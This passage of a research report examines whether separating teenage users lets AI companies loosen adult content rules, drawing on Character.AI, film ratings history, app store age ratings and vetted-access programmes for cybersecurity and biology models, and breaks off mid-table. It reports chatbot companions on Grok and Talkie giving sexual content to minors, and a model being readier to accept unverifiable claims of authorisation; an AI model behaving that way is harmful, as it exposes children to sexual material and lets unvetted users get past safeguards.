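Character.AI's marketing moved towards entertainment. *Microdramas are booming, and Character.AI is turning it into a two-way obsession* (Vivek, 2026) describes three short drama series, made with the help of AI, that the company released in July 2026. Viewers could talk to the characters after each episode. Anand had set out a plan for interactive entertainment a year earlier, before the ban, and a drama series is not in itself a sign of looser rules.

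Character.AI then went bankrupt in October 2026, less than 11 months after it excluded minors. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) mentions the lawsuits and the company's struggle to earn revenue. Because it was short of money, Character.AI had a strong motive to attract adults with sexual content, but its published rules continued to forbid such content, perhaps partly because of the lawsuits.

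### How the two cases compare

| | Meta | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of teenagers | Stricter accounts on Instagram from September 2024 and on Facebook from April 2025 | Stricter model by July 2025; no open-ended chats from November 2025 |
| Loosening for adults | Announced and carried out from January 2025 | Filter change proposed in June 2025; no documented loosening after the ban |
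| Stated reason for loosening | Free expression and fewer wrongful removals | Filter blocked harmless fiction |
| Role of teen protections in the argument | Reassurance | None that Anand mentioned |
| Measured change | Fewer removals and more graphic content, partly because of the new approach | No comparable tests before and after |

Both companies said their filters blocked too much harmless material. That argument would apply equally to a product with no teenage users, so they had little reason to mention teen protections, even if those protections had made the decision easier. Their silence is therefore only weak evidence that the protections played no part. In Meta's case, politics and the order of events on Facebook are stronger reasons to doubt a link. Nobody has yet shown that Character.AI loosened its rules.

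## Film ratings and the content they allowed

In 1968, decades before AI companies began separating teenagers from adults, American film studios replaced a single code for all films with ratings for different audiences. Altman has compared erotica in ChatGPT to R-rated films. Researchers have measured the sex and violence in hundreds of films from before and after the 1968 change, so film offers the longest record of what happens to content when an industry separates its audiences.

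Films for adults became more explicit after 1968, which loosened the general product. Later, films that children could see on their own became more violent as well. This was *ratings creep*, the growth of adult content within the same rating over time, and in this case it loosened the protected tier.

### One code for every audience

From 1934, a studio that released a film without a certificate of approval risked a $25,000 fine. To get the certificate, the film had to follow the Hays Code, which the studios' trade association, later called the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), had written in 1930. The MPAA's history *G is for Golden* (2018) lists "lustful" kissing, jokes about toilets, sympathy for criminals and ridicule of the clergy among the things the Code restricted. Adults and children got the same films, in big cities and small towns alike.

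Some of the Code's rules had little to do with children. An early version banned interracial relationships, and the chief enforcer used a rule against offending other countries to stop several anti-Nazi films. The association relaxed the ban on interracial relationships in 1956, twelve years before it separated audiences by age. That change reflected a new view of what anyone should see, so it was not a separation effect.

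By then the Code was losing its force. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that the right to free speech covered films, and *Some Like It Hot* became one of the biggest hits of 1959 despite breaking several rules. Renold, in *The Contemporary Movie Rating System in America*, writes that studios began releasing films without the association's seal. In 1966 the association weakened the Code considerably and began marking some films as "suggested for mature audiences". Like OpenAI, Hollywood began loosening its rules for adults before it had a proper system for separating adults from children.

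Jack Valenti became head of the association that year and decided that the Code no longer worked. He complained about a heated debate over whether *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?* could use the word "screw". In November 1968 he replaced the Code with four ratings. G films were for everyone. M films, later renamed PG, were for mature audiences but open to all. Children could see an R film only with a parent or guardian, and could not see an X film at all.

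Valenti later described this as a bargain. "The director is free to make any movie he wants to make", he said in 2004, but children might not be allowed to see some of the results. He linked freedom for adults to separating children from adults more explicitly than OpenAI has. The association also wanted to stop local and state censorship boards from spreading. Renold, who spent three months on the ratings board as a student intern in 1971, thought stopping those boards was the system's real purpose and that its spokesmen confused matters by presenting it as a service to parents.

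### What changed in films for adults

A team at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center tested how the ratings had affected film content. For *The Effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America’s Rating System* (2010), the team coded 855 films from 1950 to 2006, half of the 30 top-grossing films of each year. The center's *Under MPAA’s Rating System, PG-13 Movies Contain Increasingly Violent Content* (2010) explains that the team defined violence as any intentional infliction of pain or harm on a character, or evidence of an intention to harm. Sexual content covered sexual activity and behaviour leading up to it.

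Both sex and violence in films became significantly more explicit after the ratings began. For sex, only R-rated films were more explicit than films made before 1968. This is roughly the effect we would expect from separating audiences. Adults could see sexual content that the old Code had kept from everyone, while films open to children stayed about as mild as before. The Press Herald reports that sexual content levelled off in the late 1970s and then declined somewhat, so separating audiences did not make films ever more explicit.

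But the study cannot show that the ratings caused the increase, because it has no comparison group, such as films from a similar country that kept a single code. The sexual revolution was also making the public more willing to accept adult material in the late 1960s, and the old Code was collapsing anyway. Without ratings, studios might have made the same films and shown them to everyone. In that case, the ratings would have limited what children saw without loosening the content of films for adults.

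The new system also restricted adults in practice. During Renold's time on the board, it rated 107 films, and studios cut 48 of them to the board's specifications to get a lighter rating. The board gave an X to six films from major studios, but only one kept it. Four of the others, including *Dirty Harry* and *Straw Dogs*, were released with cuts and an R rating, so adults saw the cut versions too. Studios agreed to the cuts because an X could cost a film as much as half its revenue. Some newspapers refused to advertise X-rated films, and some cinemas refused to show them.

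Valenti had promised directors freedom, but studios mostly wanted the freedom of an R rating. In the system's first 50 years, the association rated more than half of films R (17,202 of 29,791), according to TheWrap's *57 Percent of All Films Got R Rating in Last 50 Years*. One reason was that the system had no rating between PG and R for its first 16 years.

### Why the studios added PG-13

That gap became a problem in May 1984, when *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom* came out with a PG rating and a scene in which a man's heart is torn from his chest. Parents complained. The film was too violent for many young children, but an R would have kept out unaccompanied 15-year-olds. The association added PG-13 that summer.

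A PG-13 rating warns parents that some material may be unsuitable for children under 13, but a child of any age can buy a ticket. Restrictions on admission start at R, which requires anyone under 17 to bring an adult. PG-13 films therefore belong to the protected tier, the films children can see on their own, and a rise in violence in PG-13 films weakens that protection.

The Pennsylvania team found that violence increased in both R and PG-13 films, and that the PG-13 films of 2001 to 2006 were significantly more violent than the R films of 1977 to 1984. A 13-year-old could see *Mission: Impossible 2* alone in 2000, but would have needed an adult to see *48 Hrs.*, a less explicitly violent film, in 1982. The team found no similar increase in sexual content.

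Ron Leone, who studies film ratings at Stonehill College, reached a similar result with a different method. Newswise, a research news service, reports that he and his colleagues coded 45 PG-13 films from 1988, 1997 and 2006 for violence, sexual content, nudity, strong language and drug use. Violence was significantly higher in 1997 and 2006 than in 1988, but none of the other four categories rose significantly. With an average of only 15 films a year, though, the study could easily have missed a modest increase in any of them. Other researchers have found some increase in sexual content over shorter periods, so the contrast with violence may be less sharp than Leone's results suggest.

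### Guns in PG-13 films

In the most widely reported study, Bushman, Jamieson and colleagues, from Ohio State University and the Annenberg center, divided films into five-minute segments and recorded which segments contained violence. For films from 1985 onwards, they also recorded whether the violence involved guns. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *More gun violence seen in top-grossing PG-13 movies* (2013) gives the sample as 945 films, again half of each year's top 30, of which 420 dated from 1985 or later. Gun violence in PG-13 films had more than tripled since 1985, and in 2012 it passed the level in R-rated films.

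The center's *Gun violence in PG-13 movies continues to climb past R-rated films* (2017) extended the series to 2015 and found no sign that the trend was stopping. It also showed how far the biggest films had moved from one rating to the other.

| Rating | Gun violence, 1985 to 2012 | Share of the 30 top-grossing films, 1985–87 to 2013–15 |
|---|---|---|
| G and PG | Fell slightly | Not reported |
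| PG-13 | Rose from about the G and PG level to above the R level | From less than a third to more than half |
| R | No significant change | From 40% to 23% |

After 1984, PG films became a little milder. Carr (2013), in *Dramatic rise of gun violence seen in PG-13 movies*, reports that the fall in gun violence in G and PG films was statistically significant. This makes sense if violent adventure films once rated PG were now rated PG-13. The James Bond films, for example, were rated PG until the mid-1980s and later PG-13. Separating younger children from teenagers seems to have protected the younger ones slightly better, at least from gun violence.

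In films for teenagers, by contrast, violence rose for 30 years and passed the level that R films used to contain. Removing the youngest children from the audience could justify a one-time increase to a level that suits a 13-year-old, but it does not obviously justify a rise that long or that large.

### How reliable the numbers are

The claim that gun violence "tripled" is weaker than it sounds because it depends on the starting level. Carr puts the figure for PG-13 films at zero in both 1985 and 1986, which cannot be tripled, so the researchers presumably compared points on a fitted trend. The Columbian, a newspaper in Washington state, reports one segment an hour in 1985 and 2.63 in 2015, less than triple. In its 2017 release, the center wrote that gun violence had "more than doubled" by 2012. The early figures also come from very few films. Less than a third of the top 30 films in those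 years were rated PG-13, and the researchers coded half of the list, so they had on average fewer than five PG-13 films a year.

The comparison with R films does not depend on that starting point, but it measures how often guns appear, not how gruesome the results are. A PG-13 film full of bloodless gunfights can therefore score higher than an R film with a single horrifying murder. A segment counts once whether it contains one shot or fifty, and the later analysis included the blasters in *Star Wars*.

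Moving films between ratings can also change the average amount of violence in each rating without making any film more violent. Suppose two PG-13 films have 0 and 2 violent segments, and three R films have 4, 6 and 8. The averages are 1 and 6. If the board re-rates the mildest R film PG-13, the averages rise to 2 and 7. That would still be ratings creep, because children could now see a film that used to be restricted, even though studios had not made more violent films. Similarly, if a company moves a group of users from one version of a chatbot to another, the rate of harmful conversations can change in both versions even if neither version's rules do.

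Both the 855-film study and the gun study cover only hits. Coyle, a film writer for the Associated Press, pointed out in *Motion picture group defends movie ratings system* that a sample of the 30 biggest films may reflect audiences' tastes as much as Hollywood's output. If the public started buying more tickets for violent films, average violence in the sample would rise even if studios made the same mix of films and the board applied the same standard. Hits are still the right films to study for judging what children watch.

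A much larger study suggests that the trend extends beyond hits. According to the Computational Social Science Lab at the University of Pennsylvania, researchers searched the dialogue of 166,534 films from 1970 to 2020 for characters saying that someone kills or murders someone. They left out questions, denials and other kinds of violence to keep the estimate conservative. The Annenberg School for Communication's *New Study Finds That Violent Language in Films Has Increased* reports a rise in such dialogue since the 1970s, and one of the researchers attributes the use of violence to competition for viewers' attention. Talk of murder is only a rough guide to what appears on screen. But if films in general became more violent, the ratings can't be the only reason PG-13 films did, although the board could still have rated more of those films R.

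### The industry's defence

Joan Graves, who ran the ratings board, responded to the gun study in November 2013. "There is more violence", she told Coyle. She said effects-heavy films, especially those based on comic books, had introduced a less realistic kind of violence that was neither graphic nor brutal. She also said that the board's standards matched those of parents, who objected more often to sex and bad language than to violence, and that the criticism was not coming from parents.

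Her point about realism fits the board's published rule, which says that PG-13 violence will generally not be "both realistic and extreme or persistent". A superhero film can have persistent violence and still qualify if the violence is unrealistic enough. The Annenberg researchers replied that removing the blood and suffering hides the consequences of shooting someone. They said nobody had shown this to be less harmful to children, and they called for research. The evidence that violent films cause real violence is mixed, so the studies of ratings provide stronger evidence that the content changed than that it did harm.

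Graves's claim about parents has some support. In 2015 the association published a survey of 1,488 parents of children aged 7 to 16. According to Reviewed's *MPAA Study*, 80% were extremely or very concerned about their children seeing graphic sex scenes, compared with 64% for graphic violence. That difference would explain why the board was stricter about sex. The survey also found that 72% of parents thought the system did a good job of advising them about the amount of violence, but a parent can find a warning accurate and still think the film should have been rated R. The association paid for the survey and did not release the raw data.

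*Parental Desensitization to Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies* (Romer, Jamieson and Jamieson, 2018) reports that parents were more willing to let children watch gun violence when it seemed justified, as it usually does when a hero is shooting. Even so, they considered such films more suitable for children older than 13. This suggests that the actual PG-13 standard is looser than parents would choose for a 13-year-old. The AI cases lack this kind of independent estimate of how strict the standard should be.

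A commercial explanation, which Graves did not offer, is that an R rating keeps out teenagers who come without an adult, and expensive films need the largest possible audience. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, cinemas agreed to enforce the R rating more strictly by asking young people for photo identification. Scott Mendelson, a box-office analyst quoted by Reviewed, says R films have been harder to market since Columbine and that studios now trim what would once have been R-rated films to fit PG-13. On this account, stricter enforcement of the R rating gave studios more reason to put violence in films that children could see without an adult.

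### What carries over to AI products

The change in adult films after 1968 makes it more believable that a teen version would lead a company to loosen its rules for adults through a separation effect, particularly for sexual content. It is much weaker evidence about compensating loosening, because few of the Code's rules protected adults from anything that could seriously hurt them. Films can't adapt to a lonely viewer over several months or reply to someone who is thinking about suicide, as chatbots can.

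A film in cinemas has one rating, so a studio that makes it more explicit may lose teenage viewers. That risk kept many films milder than they needed to be for adults alone. AI companies mostly avoid this risk because a company with two versions of a chatbot can loosen one for adults and keep its teenage users in the other. If anything, the film record may understate how far companies could loosen rules for adults when they can serve both groups at once.

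Ratings creep is relevant to a different question, whether the teen version will stay strict. A company could gradually relax it while keeping the same name, because teenagers are leaving for a rival or because adults placed in it by mistake keep complaining. Meta's teen settings are inspired by PG-13, a rating that kept its name but now allows much more violence than it did in 1985. Relaxing the teen version would also weaken the case for looser adult rules.

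The ratings board has some independence that an AI company's policy team lacks. A studio can't rate its own film PG-13, and all the studios face the same standard, so none can gain an advantage by quietly loosening the rules for itself. The MPAA's *CEO Letter* adds that the raters are parents from different parts of the country and that the association regularly surveys parents. OpenAI, by contrast, writes the rules for both versions of ChatGPT, trains the model to follow them, decides which users get which version and evaluates the results.

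But the board belongs to the studios' own association, and Renold saw studios influence it. *The Last Picture Show* went from X to R without any cuts after the studio spoke privately with the board's chairman, who did not consult the other members. Renold resigned in disagreement, and the account is more than 50 years old, so it may not describe the board today. But Romer, who worked on most of the Annenberg studies, argued more recently in *The MPAA ratings for violence and sex* that the system is useful mainly to the industry.

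The ratings board's standard also changed even though the board was independent of individual studios. Graves said the system was meant to "reflect standards rather than set them", so if parents get used to more violence, the board can allow more of it and still do its job. An AI company that surveys parents about its teen rules would have the same problem. Testing against a fixed standard would guard against this, but OpenAI's safety scores don't have one either.

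Researchers could detect the change in what PG-13 allowed only because films don't change after release. A researcher in 2013 could watch a film from 1985 and count the same gunfights its original audience saw. AI companies replace their models every few months, and once a company withdraws a model, outsiders can no longer ask it the questions they ask newer ones.

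## App store ratings for apps with more than one mode

App store ratings put some of the same pressure on AI companies that a single film rating puts on studios. ChatGPT's adult and teenage users download the same app, with the same age rating. If that rating depends on the most permissive thing the app can do, a company that loosens its rules for adults could lose some of its teenage users. A protected tier would let the company loosen those rules without losing teenagers, provided the tier can keep the rating low.

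Apple's rules mostly deter loosening, but they have exceptions, and they depend heavily on how developers describe their own apps.

### How an app gets its rating

Apple calculates an app's age rating from a questionnaire the developer fills in. According to Apple's *Set an app age rating*, the developer first declares any parental controls, age checks and features such as messaging, then states how often each kind of sensitive content appears. The developer can raise the calculated rating but not lower it, and must raise it if the app's own terms set a higher minimum age. A chatbot whose terms require users to be 18 therefore needs an 18+ rating, even if its answers are mild.

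According to MacRumors (2025), Apple replaced its 12+ and 17+ age ratings with 13+, 16+ and 18+ in July 2025 and kept 4+ and 9+. It assigned existing apps new ratings based on the answers their developers had already given. Developers had until 31 January 2026 to answer new questions, and 9to5Mac reports that Apple told them to include what AI assistants and chatbots produce in their answers. The table shows the entries in Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* that matter most for chatbots.

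| What the app includes | Lowest possible rating |
|---|---|
| Parental controls or age checks | 4+ |
| Infrequent suggestive themes | 9+ |
| Infrequent sexual content that is not explicit | 13+ |
| Frequent suggestive themes, or unrestricted web access | 16+ |
| Frequent sexual content that is not explicit | 18+ |
| A virtual companion that engages users in sexual or romantic content | 18+ |
| Explicit sexual content, even if infrequent | Not allowed in the store |

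Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require developers to answer its age-rating questions honestly. Apple relies on those answers, but its staff also review every app and sometimes object to a rating. In 2023, Apple refused an update that added ChatGPT-based writing tools to BlueMail, an email app with a 4+ rating. MacRumors' *Apple Seemingly Restricting Generative AI Apps to 17+ or Older* (2023) reports that Apple asked the developer to raise the rating to 17+ or filter the content.

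A reviewer can't read every answer a chatbot might give, and a company can change the model on its servers without submitting a new version of the app. In autumn 2026, Apple tightened its rule against changing an app's features after approval. The rule targets deception, such as an app that reveals a tool for making fake nude images only after Apple has approved it. It would be much harder to apply to a chatbot that gradually becomes more willing to discuss sex, which would be a kind of ratings creep.

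Google also starts with a questionnaire, but outside bodies set most of the ratings. Google's *Content rating requirements for apps, games, and the ads served on both* names the ESRB for the Americas and PEGI for most of Europe. Each body uses its own method and can change a rating after a review. The ESRB's Teen rating means 13 and over, and Mature means 17 and over. Developers must retake the questionnaire if they change the app in a way that affects their answers, and Google can remove an app whose developer misrepresents it.

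Ratings block downloads mainly when parents set a device to refuse apps above a chosen rating. Apple also lets parents approve each download. Google automatically stops users it has identified as minors from getting 18+ apps, but only in the European Economic Area, Australia, Brazil, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Help Net Security's *Apple blocks 18+ app downloads in select markets* describes a similar restriction on Apple's store. Raising an app's rating from 13+ to 16+ therefore affects few children whose parents have set no limits, while raising it to 18+ can stop minors across whole countries from downloading it.

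### Can a protected mode keep the rating low?

Apple generally bases an app's rating on the content with the highest minimum age. The developer declares what the app includes, not what each user can reach. Parental controls and age checks do not raise the rating, and they do not normally lower it. Apple's *Design safe and age‑appropriate experiences for your apps and games* explains that they appear as labels on the app's page, where they may reassure a parent.

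Apple recently applied this approach to AI companions. According to a notice published alongside Apple's *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, from 16 November 2026 developers who update an app must declare whether it includes a virtual companion that engages users in sexual or romantic content. Developers must answer for all apps by 12 January 2027. Apps with such a companion will be rated at least 18+, and Apple lists no exception for apps that make the companion available only to adults.

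This could affect ChatGPT, because OpenAI wants it to flirt with adults who ask. Apple's definition covers a persistent character, an avatar or a "conversational companion", but it is unclear whether a general assistant that flirts on request counts. If it does, the whole app would be rated 18+, including the teen version. OpenAI would then have to remove flirtation from the iPhone app, release the teen version as a separate app or lose many of its teenage users.

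ChatGPT's planned adult mode faces a stricter limit. Apple bans "explicit descriptions" of sexual activity intended to arouse, regardless of an app's rating or how well it checks users' ages. OpenAI could probably offer its most explicit erotica only outside the iPhone app, for example on its website.

Apple does, however, let an age check keep an app's rating lower in two situations. The clearer one concerns social media. An app with a social feed is normally rated at least 13+, but PPC Land (2026) explains that it may get a lower rating if the developer uses Apple's age signal to turn the feed off for children under 13. Older users still get the feed, so restricting one group can lower the app's rating for everyone. Apple does not lower its ratings this way in Brazil, South Korea or Vietnam.

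The other exception covers apps that host chatbots or other software from outside the app. These apps may offer software that exceeds their own rating if they label it and restrict it by "verified or declared age". A 13+ app could therefore contain an adult chatbot that asks only for a date of birth. Apple does not explain whether the exception covers characters a company builds into its own chatbot, and a romantic character might now push the app to 18+ anyway.

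A protected mode could also help a looser app get a lower age rating, because the rating depends on whether sexual content is "infrequent" or "frequent". Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 conversations, 50 of them with a flirtatious character, and 40 of those 50 turn sexual. Sexual conversations are then 4% of the total but 80% of those with the character. Apple's definitions don't set a threshold or specify which share matters. A developer who used the first figure could answer "infrequent" and get 13+, while the second figure would point to "frequent" and 18+. Adding a popular teen version with no sexual content would lower the overall share further without making the adult version any milder. The new question about companions closes this gap for romantic characters, because developers only have to say whether the app has them, but the gap remains for other sexual content.

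Google's system is more flexible about mixed apps. PEGI can give an app a "parental guidance" label instead of an age if the app offers a wide range of content that nobody can classify in advance. Google requires dating apps to block minors, but its *Age-Restricted Content and Functionality* exempts apps where dating is incidental, provided they keep minors out of those features. *Requirements for apps with incidental dating or matchmaking features* lets developers choose the method but warns that an easily bypassed check may not count. The exemption concerns who can download the app, not its rating, and neither page mentions AI companions. But the exemption rewards the same design, in which one app serves everyone and an internal check protects children.

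### Grok's companions and its 12+ rating

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how low an age rating a permissive app could get. In July 2025, the app was rated 12+ on Apple's store while offering animated companions that users could talk to, including a flirtatious anime-style character called Ani. 9to5Mac contrasted that rating with tests by the journalist Casey Newton, who found that Ani would describe virtual sex, including bondage. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, urged listeners to complain to Apple in *The Danger of Grok’s New AI Companions*.

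In August 2025, the store page for xAI's *Grok* openly advertised the companions. It described one, Valentine, as "a romantic male with poetic charm". Yet xAI had declared only infrequent or mild suggestive themes, swearing and medical information. Under Apple's old categories, the first two led to a 9+ rating and medical information led to 12+. On those answers, the medical information determined Grok's age limit, and the companion Ani had no effect on it. Frequent or intense sexual content would have led to 17+.

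Grok also had a children's setting, Kids Mode, which parents could lock with a PIN, but some users found Ani still active in it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI company is releasing a new version of its chatbot*. In January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) tested Grok with accounts for users aged 13 to 17. According to Protect Young Eyes' *Grok App Review*, a guide for parents, the testers got sexually suggestive answers even in Kids Mode and found that Grok could rarely tell a teenager from an adult.

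There is no sign that Kids Mode helped Grok keep its low age rating. Under Apple's rules, the mode did not count toward a lower rating, and xAI's answers about how often sensitive content appeared were enough to result in a 12+ rating. Kids Mode may still have made the app look safer to parents.

Grok's Apple rating had risen to 13+ by January 2026, probably because Apple had abolished 12+. A Protect Young Eyes review from around the middle of the year lists it as 16+. By June, xAI was declaring infrequent sexual content or nudity, which leads only to a 13+ rating, so the company may have chosen a higher rating or declared unrestricted web access. Grok's Google Play rating was Teen in both reviews.

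Apple put more direct pressure on xAI after people used Grok to make sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. It found that Grok and the social network X had broken its guidelines. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) reports that Apple demanded a plan for moderating content and rejected xAI's first fix. Removal from the store would have hurt xAI far more than a higher age rating.

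By 23 November 2026, a week after Apple introduced its question about companions, Grok's App Store description no longer mentioned them. SpaceXSI, now listed as Grok's developer, still declared only infrequent sexual content, and the page had no label for dating or companions. The company may have removed the characters or only stopped advertising them. Its answer to Apple's question, due by 12 January, should help show which. If Grok still has romantic companions, an honest answer would make the whole app 18+, regardless of Kids Mode.

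Apple's removal of another companion app, Talkie, suggests that app stores often act only after outsiders find a problem. Apple removed the app, which had 11 million monthly users, on 25 November after reports that its characters had sent sexual messages to children (Sorace, 2026, *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*). AppleInsider's *AI chatbot companion app Talkie pulled from Apple App Store after investigation* (2026) gives sexual content as Apple's reason. Three days later, Kowalski reported that Talkie still had a Teen rating on Google Play in the United States (2026, *Apple Pulls Talkie From the App Store*).

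### State laws that make app stores check ages

Some American states now require app stores to determine their users' ages. A federal court suspended Texas's law, SB 2420, but a later ruling allowed it to take effect, and Apple began applying it to new accounts in the state on 4 June 2026. Apple must establish the user's age and get a parent's consent before anyone under 18 downloads an app or makes an in-app purchase. Parents can later withdraw their consent. Apple also shares new account holders' age categories with apps that request them, a practice that began in Utah on 6 May and in Louisiana on 1 July.

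Apple objected to the Texas law on privacy grounds, arguing that people would have to hand over sensitive information just to download a weather app. The law appeals to AI companies because another company does much of the age checking.

The laws move only part of the responsibility to app stores. The store passes on an age category, but the developer still has to decide what a 14-year-old may see. Help Net Security notes that developers may also have their own legal duty to confirm that users are adults. A company told that a user is 14 will find it harder to argue that it mistook them for an adult.

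Better age checks can justify somewhat looser adult rules. In the earlier worked example, the best adult setting was 0.521 when the company mistook one in ten teenagers for adults. If store signals cut that to one in fifty, the best setting would fall to 0.504, and this extra loosening would be part of the separation effect. But a company would loosen its rules too much if it assumed the signals covered everyone, because they apply only to new accounts in a few states and do not cover a child who uses the chatbot's website or a parent's phone.

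The Texas law may also discourage large changes to the rules. A company must get parents' consent again when it makes a "significant change" to an app that a minor uses. Apple lets developers decide what counts, but suggests that a new age rating may. If looser adult rules raised ChatGPT's age rating from 13+ to 18+, OpenAI might have to ask the parents of affected Texan teenagers to approve the app again. A series of smaller changes that did not change the rating could avoid this.

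A company could also defend itself by pointing out that a parent had approved the app. But a parent who approves a 13+ app with a teen mode has probably not considered what the adult version would say if the company mistook their child for an adult.

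## Looser versions for businesses, governments and vetted specialists

In cybersecurity and biology, AI companies often keep strict rules on the general product and give a looser version to people they have approved. This arrangement, known as *vetted access*, is the reverse of the one they use for teenagers. It might help keep the general product strict, because professionals who need more can use the looser version. Or it might make looser behaviour seem normal, leading companies to allow it in later releases of the general product.

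### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which use the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards let the company offer Fable to everyone. Cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards in their field.

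When a classifier flags a request to Fable, Claude's apps usually pass it to an older, less capable model rather than refuse it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. The user may still get an answer, but from a model that would be less useful to an attacker.

The safeguards seem to interfere little with most scientific work. On one test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The safeguards interfere much more with a virologist's ordinary work, almost all of which falls within the restricted area.

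Biology is hard to filter because harmless and dangerous research can look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A filter can't determine from the request alone whether the person asking wants to make a medicine or a poison, but vetted access adds information about who that person is.

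### Who gets the looser version

Anthropic has separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the cybersecurity programme has had three levels since 6 October 2026.

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
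| Red Team Access | Authorised attempts to break into systems | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access must have a paid plan and a government photo ID, and must describe their security work. They may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, an organisation must also run background checks on its staff and show evidence of its expertise, such as professional certifications. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access.

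Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* states that the life sciences programme changes only the biology safeguards. A biologist approved under it is still subject to all the others, including those on cybersecurity.

The checks resemble those for adults who want to leave ChatGPT's teen version, but a genuine security researcher whom Anthropic fails to recognise stays under the stricter rules, whereas a teenager whom OpenAI fails to recognise gets the looser ones. The danger here is that Anthropic approves the wrong person or lets a criminal take over an approved account. It therefore normally stores approved users' conversations for monitoring, and from 15 December 2026 it will require stronger login security for Defense Access.

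The model can't do this vetting itself. In its safety report on the 5.1 models, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat readier than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it could not verify. Fable 5.1 is the same model, so its filters have to make up for this weakness.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. In April, it announced it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant it had trained to be "cyber-permissive", meaning more willing to help with security work. Anthropic's November comparison of cybersecurity scores includes a later model, GPT-6 Cyber.

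The programme covers defensive work on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. OpenAI still prohibits approved users from stealing data, creating malicious software or running destructive tests.

OpenAI changed GPT-5.4-Cyber's behaviour through training, whereas Mythos and Fable differ in their system-level safeguards. Anthropic's approach makes it technically easier for looser behaviour to spread, because the company can adjust a filter to give Fable's users something Mythos already does, while OpenAI would have to train its general model to be more permissive. The approaches partly overlap, because OpenAI also offers approved users more precise safeguards on its other models.

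### Rules for consumers, developers, businesses and governments

Approved users get looser safeguards but must still follow the same usage policy. Anthropic's policy applies in full at every level of its cybersecurity programme, and OpenAI's also still applies. Even at the highest level, for example, Anthropic bans extortion, election interference and attacks that destroy data on a large scale.

Developers who build on OpenAI's models can change many defaults, such as whether a chatbot swears, but they can't override root or system rules, such as the ban on erotica. Developers who build on Anthropic's Fable have less choice over its safeguards. They must configure the handover to an older model themselves, while users of Claude's own apps get it automatically.

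Large businesses can also get looser monitoring. Anthropic keeps Fable and Mythos conversations for 30 days by default, but it is introducing a system that lets business customers store them on infrastructure they control. Automated checks still run, but by default the customer does any human review instead of Anthropic. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable without Anthropic retaining their data. Some can also use the looser cybersecurity safeguards for internal work without data retention. These customers have the same written rules as everyone else, but Anthropic is less able to notice if they break them.

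Protections for minors also depend on the type of customer. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on personal plans, so a teenager who uses ChatGPT through an organisation may have to rely on that organisation's rules. In 2024, Anthropic kept its own app adults-only but began letting other organisations build products for minors on Claude if they added safeguards such as age checks, content filters and monitoring. Anthropic therefore couldn't cite a teen version of its own as a reason to loosen its adult rules.

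Anthropic has made exceptions to the policy itself for governments. In June 2024, it announced that contracts with selected government agencies could allow lawful foreign intelligence analysis, which its general policy restricted. It kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, weapons design, censorship and malicious hacking. These exceptions go further than the cybersecurity programme, which changes only how Anthropic enforces its rules.

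### Does vetted access keep the general product strict?

Anthropic planned tighter safeguards for its general product together with a way for security professionals to get around them. On 7 April 2026, it gave Mythos Preview, an earlier model, to a group of large companies and more than 40 other organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) also announced new safeguards for a forthcoming general model and said that security professionals could apply to a verification programme if the safeguards got in the way of their work.

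A security blogger describes being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved for the programme that afternoon (AppSec Santa, 2026). Without that option, the blogger would have had more reason to demand looser rules for everyone.

Anthropic has used the same approach in biology. In August 2026, it acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It proposed vetted access as the solution, while continuing to send general users' requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. OpenAI has similarly described combining cybersecurity safeguards that "rise with capability" with separate routes that help legitimate defenders work faster.

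Companies could also have a commercial reason to keep the general product strict, since access to the looser version is worth more when few people have it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access lets both companies control their most capable cybersecurity models while still selling them. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 have the same price per token, the unit of text Anthropic bills for. If Anthropic were restricting Fable mainly to sell Mythos, we would expect Mythos to cost more.

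It is harder to know what Anthropic would have done without vetted access. It might have loosened Fable's rules to satisfy professionals, or it might not have released Fable at all. In April, it said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Before Fable's launch, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Vetted access may have mattered mostly because it gave Anthropic time to build those safeguards.

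### Has the looser behaviour spread?

Anthropic has changed the safeguards on its most capable general model several times since vetted access began.

| Date in 2026 | Change for general users | Direction | Reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|---|
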